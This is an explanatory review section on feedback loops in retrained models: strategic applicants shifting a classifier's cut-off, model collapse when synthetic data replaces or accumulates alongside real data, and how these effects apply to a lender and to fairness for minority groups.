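Applicants gather at the cut-off, where the classifier labels all of them as qualified although some are not. The next classifier learns that people with these features are almost always qualified, so it lowers the cut-off. Xie and Zhang illustrate this with four students, two of them qualified. Four new applicants adapt, and the classifier labels all four as qualified, although only three are. After experts add one positive and one negative case, the share of positive labels in the pool has risen from 50% to 70%.

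They prove that the acceptance rate rises with every retraining. If expert labels are scarce enough, the college eventually accepts everyone. How scarce they must be depends on the population, but the acceptance rate tended towards 100% in many of their experiments with one expert label for every 20 model labels.

Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall, because a lower cut-off gives people less reason to improve. Suppose scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and the chance of being qualified is (score/100)², or 25% at a score of 50 and 64% at 80. Suppose also that anyone up to 30 points below the cut-off raises their score to reach it.

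| Cut-off | Accepted | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 39.6% |
| 60 | 70% | 37.8% |
| 40 | 90% | 36.0% |
| None | 100% | 33.3% |

Xie and Zhang prove that the qualified share never increases after the first adaptation if higher scores are at least as common as lower ones and an extra point helps at least as much at higher scores as at lower ones. The share still can't fall below its level without any adaptation, which is 33.3% here. They ran 15 rounds of retraining on two synthetic datasets, a synthetic population based on German credit data, and a real credit-approval dataset. Acceptance rose and the qualified share fell in all four, although only one dataset met all the conditions.

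One proposed remedy is to draw the labels at random. An applicant with an estimated 70% chance of being qualified gets a positive label with 70% probability. This stabilises both rates but preserves any bias in the expert labels.

That bias matters when the college compares groups. Suppose groups A and B are identical, but experts overrate A. With the original labels, B has the lower acceptance rate until the college accepts everyone. With random labels for both groups, the gap stays the same. With random labels for A and the original labels for B, the gap closes and then reverses. Xie and Zhang suggest stopping when the gap is smallest, which was after five rounds in one simulation. This method offsets one error with another, and the college has to stop at the right time.

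They also examine a rule that requires equal acceptance rates in every round. The rule lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, so its members have less reason to improve. In some populations, the group would overtake the other in the next round without the rule. If applicants know the cut-off accurately enough, the group remains disadvantaged under the rule, meaning that its acceptance rate would be lower than the other group's if the college dropped the rule. While the rule is in force, both groups are accepted at the same rate, so the disadvantaged group benefits in the short run.

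### When predictions overwrite outcomes

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) simulates two systems that, unlike the college, gradually lose their original data. The model predicts a number, such as a house price, and people who see the prediction may settle on a price close to it. The price they choose then becomes training data.

One system uses a sliding window that starts with 600 of 2,000 records, and each new record replaces the oldest. The other system, called a sampling update, keeps all 2,000 records but overwrites their outcomes one at a time. Two settings control the feedback: the share of new outcomes that depend on a prediction, and how widely those outcomes scatter around it.

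Both systems behaved similarly. The model's measured error shrank towards zero when every new outcome exactly matched its prediction, and grew without limit when every outcome depended on a prediction but scattered widely around it. The error stayed about the same when only 10% of outcomes depended on predictions and the scatter was moderate.

An error near zero is misleading here because the model is compared with outcomes that its own predictions produced. The house prices could be far from what buyers would have paid without the model. The experiments used simple regression models on synthetic data. Neither system let its dataset grow, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the model were retrained on all accumulated data.

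### Replacing or accumulating

The clearest comparison of the two rules comes from generative models, which produce text or images. Developers train them on material from the web, and earlier models produced a growing share of it. Researchers call the loss of quality that can result "model collapse".

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed the problem with linear regression. The first model trains on T real examples with d features and random noise of variance σ². It then labels T examples, with fresh noise of the same size, for the next model, and so on. If each new dataset replaces the last, the expected error of the nth model is

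σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

If the data accumulate, the error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When each new dataset replaces the last, each model retains all the noise of the previous dataset and adds its own. When the datasets accumulate, the nth is only 1/n of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which explains only part of its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third scheme, which discards the old data but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool. The table gives each scheme's error as a multiple of the first model's error.

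| Model | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A similar pattern appeared in language models trained on short stories. Replacing the old data increased the error at every model size tested, while accumulating data kept the error steady or reduced it. Accumulation also kept the error roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates images of faces, the error still rose, but much more slowly than with replacement.

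Researchers disagree about how worrying these results are, partly because they measure different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. They argue that many of the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete all their earlier data in every round, which is unrealistic for large language models. The assumption is more realistic in lending, because a lender that follows the latest-batch rule does discard its earlier data each round.

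### Fresh data and growing batches

Two papers from 2026 add new real data in each round. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, mainly studied the latest-batch rule. Let R₀ be the first model's expected squared error and r the share of real data in each later batch. With large batches of equal size, the error settles at about

R₀ / [1 − (1 − r)²]

This is 1.3 times R₀ if half the data are real and 5.3 times R₀ if 10% are. If the batches grow without limit and r stays constant, the error falls to zero.

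With no new real data, accumulating batches helps when they are of equal size. It can also be more accurate when batches grow. If every batch is synthetic and twice as large as the one before, a simple calculation gives an eventual error of about 2R₀ when training on the latest batch and 1.4R₀ when training on all the data. Bakshi and Chakraborty, however, find no extra benefit from accumulation when batches grow, and suggest that standard retraining on the latest batch is preferable because it needs less memory.

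Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for estimates trained on all accumulated data to converge to the truth. They estimate the mean and spread of normally distributed data from a pool in which real and synthetic records are indistinguishable. The estimates converge if and only if a sum over batches grows without limit, where each batch's term is the share of real data in the batch times the batch's share of the pool when it is added.

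Any constant share of real data satisfies the condition. With batches of equal size, the share can fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/log t in batch t is enough, but 1/√t falls too fast. If no new real data arrive, the squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its initial value.

Together, the two papers' results give a case in which discarding old data is better. Suppose the real share of batch t is 1/t and the batch size grows as t². The latest-batch rule then converges to the truth by Bakshi and Chakraborty's result. The all-data rule does not, because the products in Turgeman and Tirer's condition shrink as 1/t² and their sum is finite. The number of real records grows with each batch, but old synthetic records have too much weight in the pool.

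With equal-sized batches and a constant share of real data, training on all accumulated data converges, but training on only the latest batch does not. Convergence can be extremely slow when little of the new data is real. If most of it is real, halving the squared error takes twice as much data, as usual. If 10% is real, it takes 32 times as much, and if 1% is real, about 10¹⁵ times as much. Hardt proved the same rate for pools of real and model-generated text.

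### How far this applies to a lender

Training on all accumulated data keeps later models close to the first dataset, whether or not that dataset is accurate, as in the hospital simulations. For example, Gerstgrasser and colleagues treated short stories as real data, although earlier language models had written them. A lender's first dataset comes from its first policy, so accumulation preserves whatever selection that policy made.

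In a hypothetical score band, a lender's first 100 borrowers all came through one broker, and 60% of them repaid. Other people in the band would repay 75% of the time, but the lender doesn't record who came through the broker. In each later batch, it refuses 100 applicants and randomly labels each as repaid or defaulted, using its current estimate of the band's repayment rate as the probability of repayment.

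Under the all-data rule, the estimate stays near 60% and has about a 1% chance of ever reaching the 70% needed to reopen lending. Under the latest-batch rule, the estimate drifts at random and reaches 70% about four times in five. The lender then makes real loans and discovers its mistake. This discovery is luck, since the estimate would be just as likely to reach 70% if the band's true repayment rate were 40%. Still, the all-data rule's stability, which protects a language model, would keep this lender from correcting its error.

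Another difference is that people keep adding new writing to the web regardless of what a language model generates, whereas a lender gets a real outcome only when it grants a loan. Turgeman and Tirer's condition would therefore have to hold separately for each kind of applicant. For applicants whom every policy refuses, the real share of every batch is zero, so the sum of those shares never grows.

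Lenders know which of their outcomes are real, which gives them a large advantage over developers who collect text from the web. Suppose a lender accepts 5% of a band as a test and uses its model to fill in labels for the other 95%. Halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as much data if the lender mixes the two kinds of label, but only twice as much if it ignores the invented ones. Estimating repayment from real outcomes alone is simpler and far more accurate here.

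Refused applicants' features are real, but the model supplies their labels. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that retraining on data with no new information about the truth can't do better than the best use of the original data. The refused applicants' forms do add new information, which FairAll used, but none about who would repay.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues always generated synthetic data with some randomness and left deterministic generation to future work. A lender that labels applicants with a fixed cut-off has no such randomness, so it is closer to Xie and Zhang's college, which kept all its data and could still end up accepting everyone.

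### Effects on smaller groups

A model's average error can stay low while it gets worse for a minority. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the face generator on accumulated data, its images still varied by gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the loss of rare cases may disproportionately affect marginalised groups.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, measured such effects in chains of image classifiers. Each classifier trained on labels from the one before, so old labels disappeared, as they do under the latest-batch rule. On two digit datasets in which colour stood in for group membership, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations and the gaps between groups widened. When a chain of generative models also supplied the images, the minority group in a celebrity-face dataset eventually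 vanished from the generated images.

A standard accuracy check would have missed much of this. Measured against the previous classifier's labels, each new classifier was almost 100% accurate and appeared nearly free of one kind of unfairness. The decline was visible only on the original test data.

Using original data for half of each training set greatly slowed the decline. It didn't remove the problem, because in these simulations, groups that the classifier treated badly also became rarer in the original data, just as dissatisfied users do in Hashimoto and colleagues' model.

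Language models can also become more biased before their general performance drops much. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on professional biographies it had written. Each round discarded the previous round's biographies. In one version, the model completed the openings of real biographies, and each round of training started from the previous model's parameters.

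| Measure | Trained on human text | After 1 round | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in recognising professions | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 42.1 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Perplexity (lower means more predictable text) | 16.1 | 13.6 | 10.6 |

The gender gap grew in the first round, when the knowledge score had barely changed. Perplexity improved throughout, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement mainly shows that the text became more predictable. The evidence on bias is less uniform than the table suggests. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gender gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but was back to 13.5 after five, by which time the model had become much worse at recognising professions. A separate test compared the likelihoods the model assigned to paired sentences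 that differ in a gender stereotype. The gap in likelihood grew by over a third in both versions, but the share of pairs in which the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher likelihood showed no steady trend.

None of these group experiments compares replacement with full accumulation. Wyllie and colleagues tested another remedy, which fills each training batch with roughly equal numbers from every combination of group and label. It reduced the gaps in acceptance rates and error rates on three of four datasets, but the gap in error rates began to grow again after about 15 generations on one of the digit datasets. It didn't improve fairness on the fourth dataset, which has faces from seven racial groups, because the image generator produced too few faces from six of those groups to fill the quotas.
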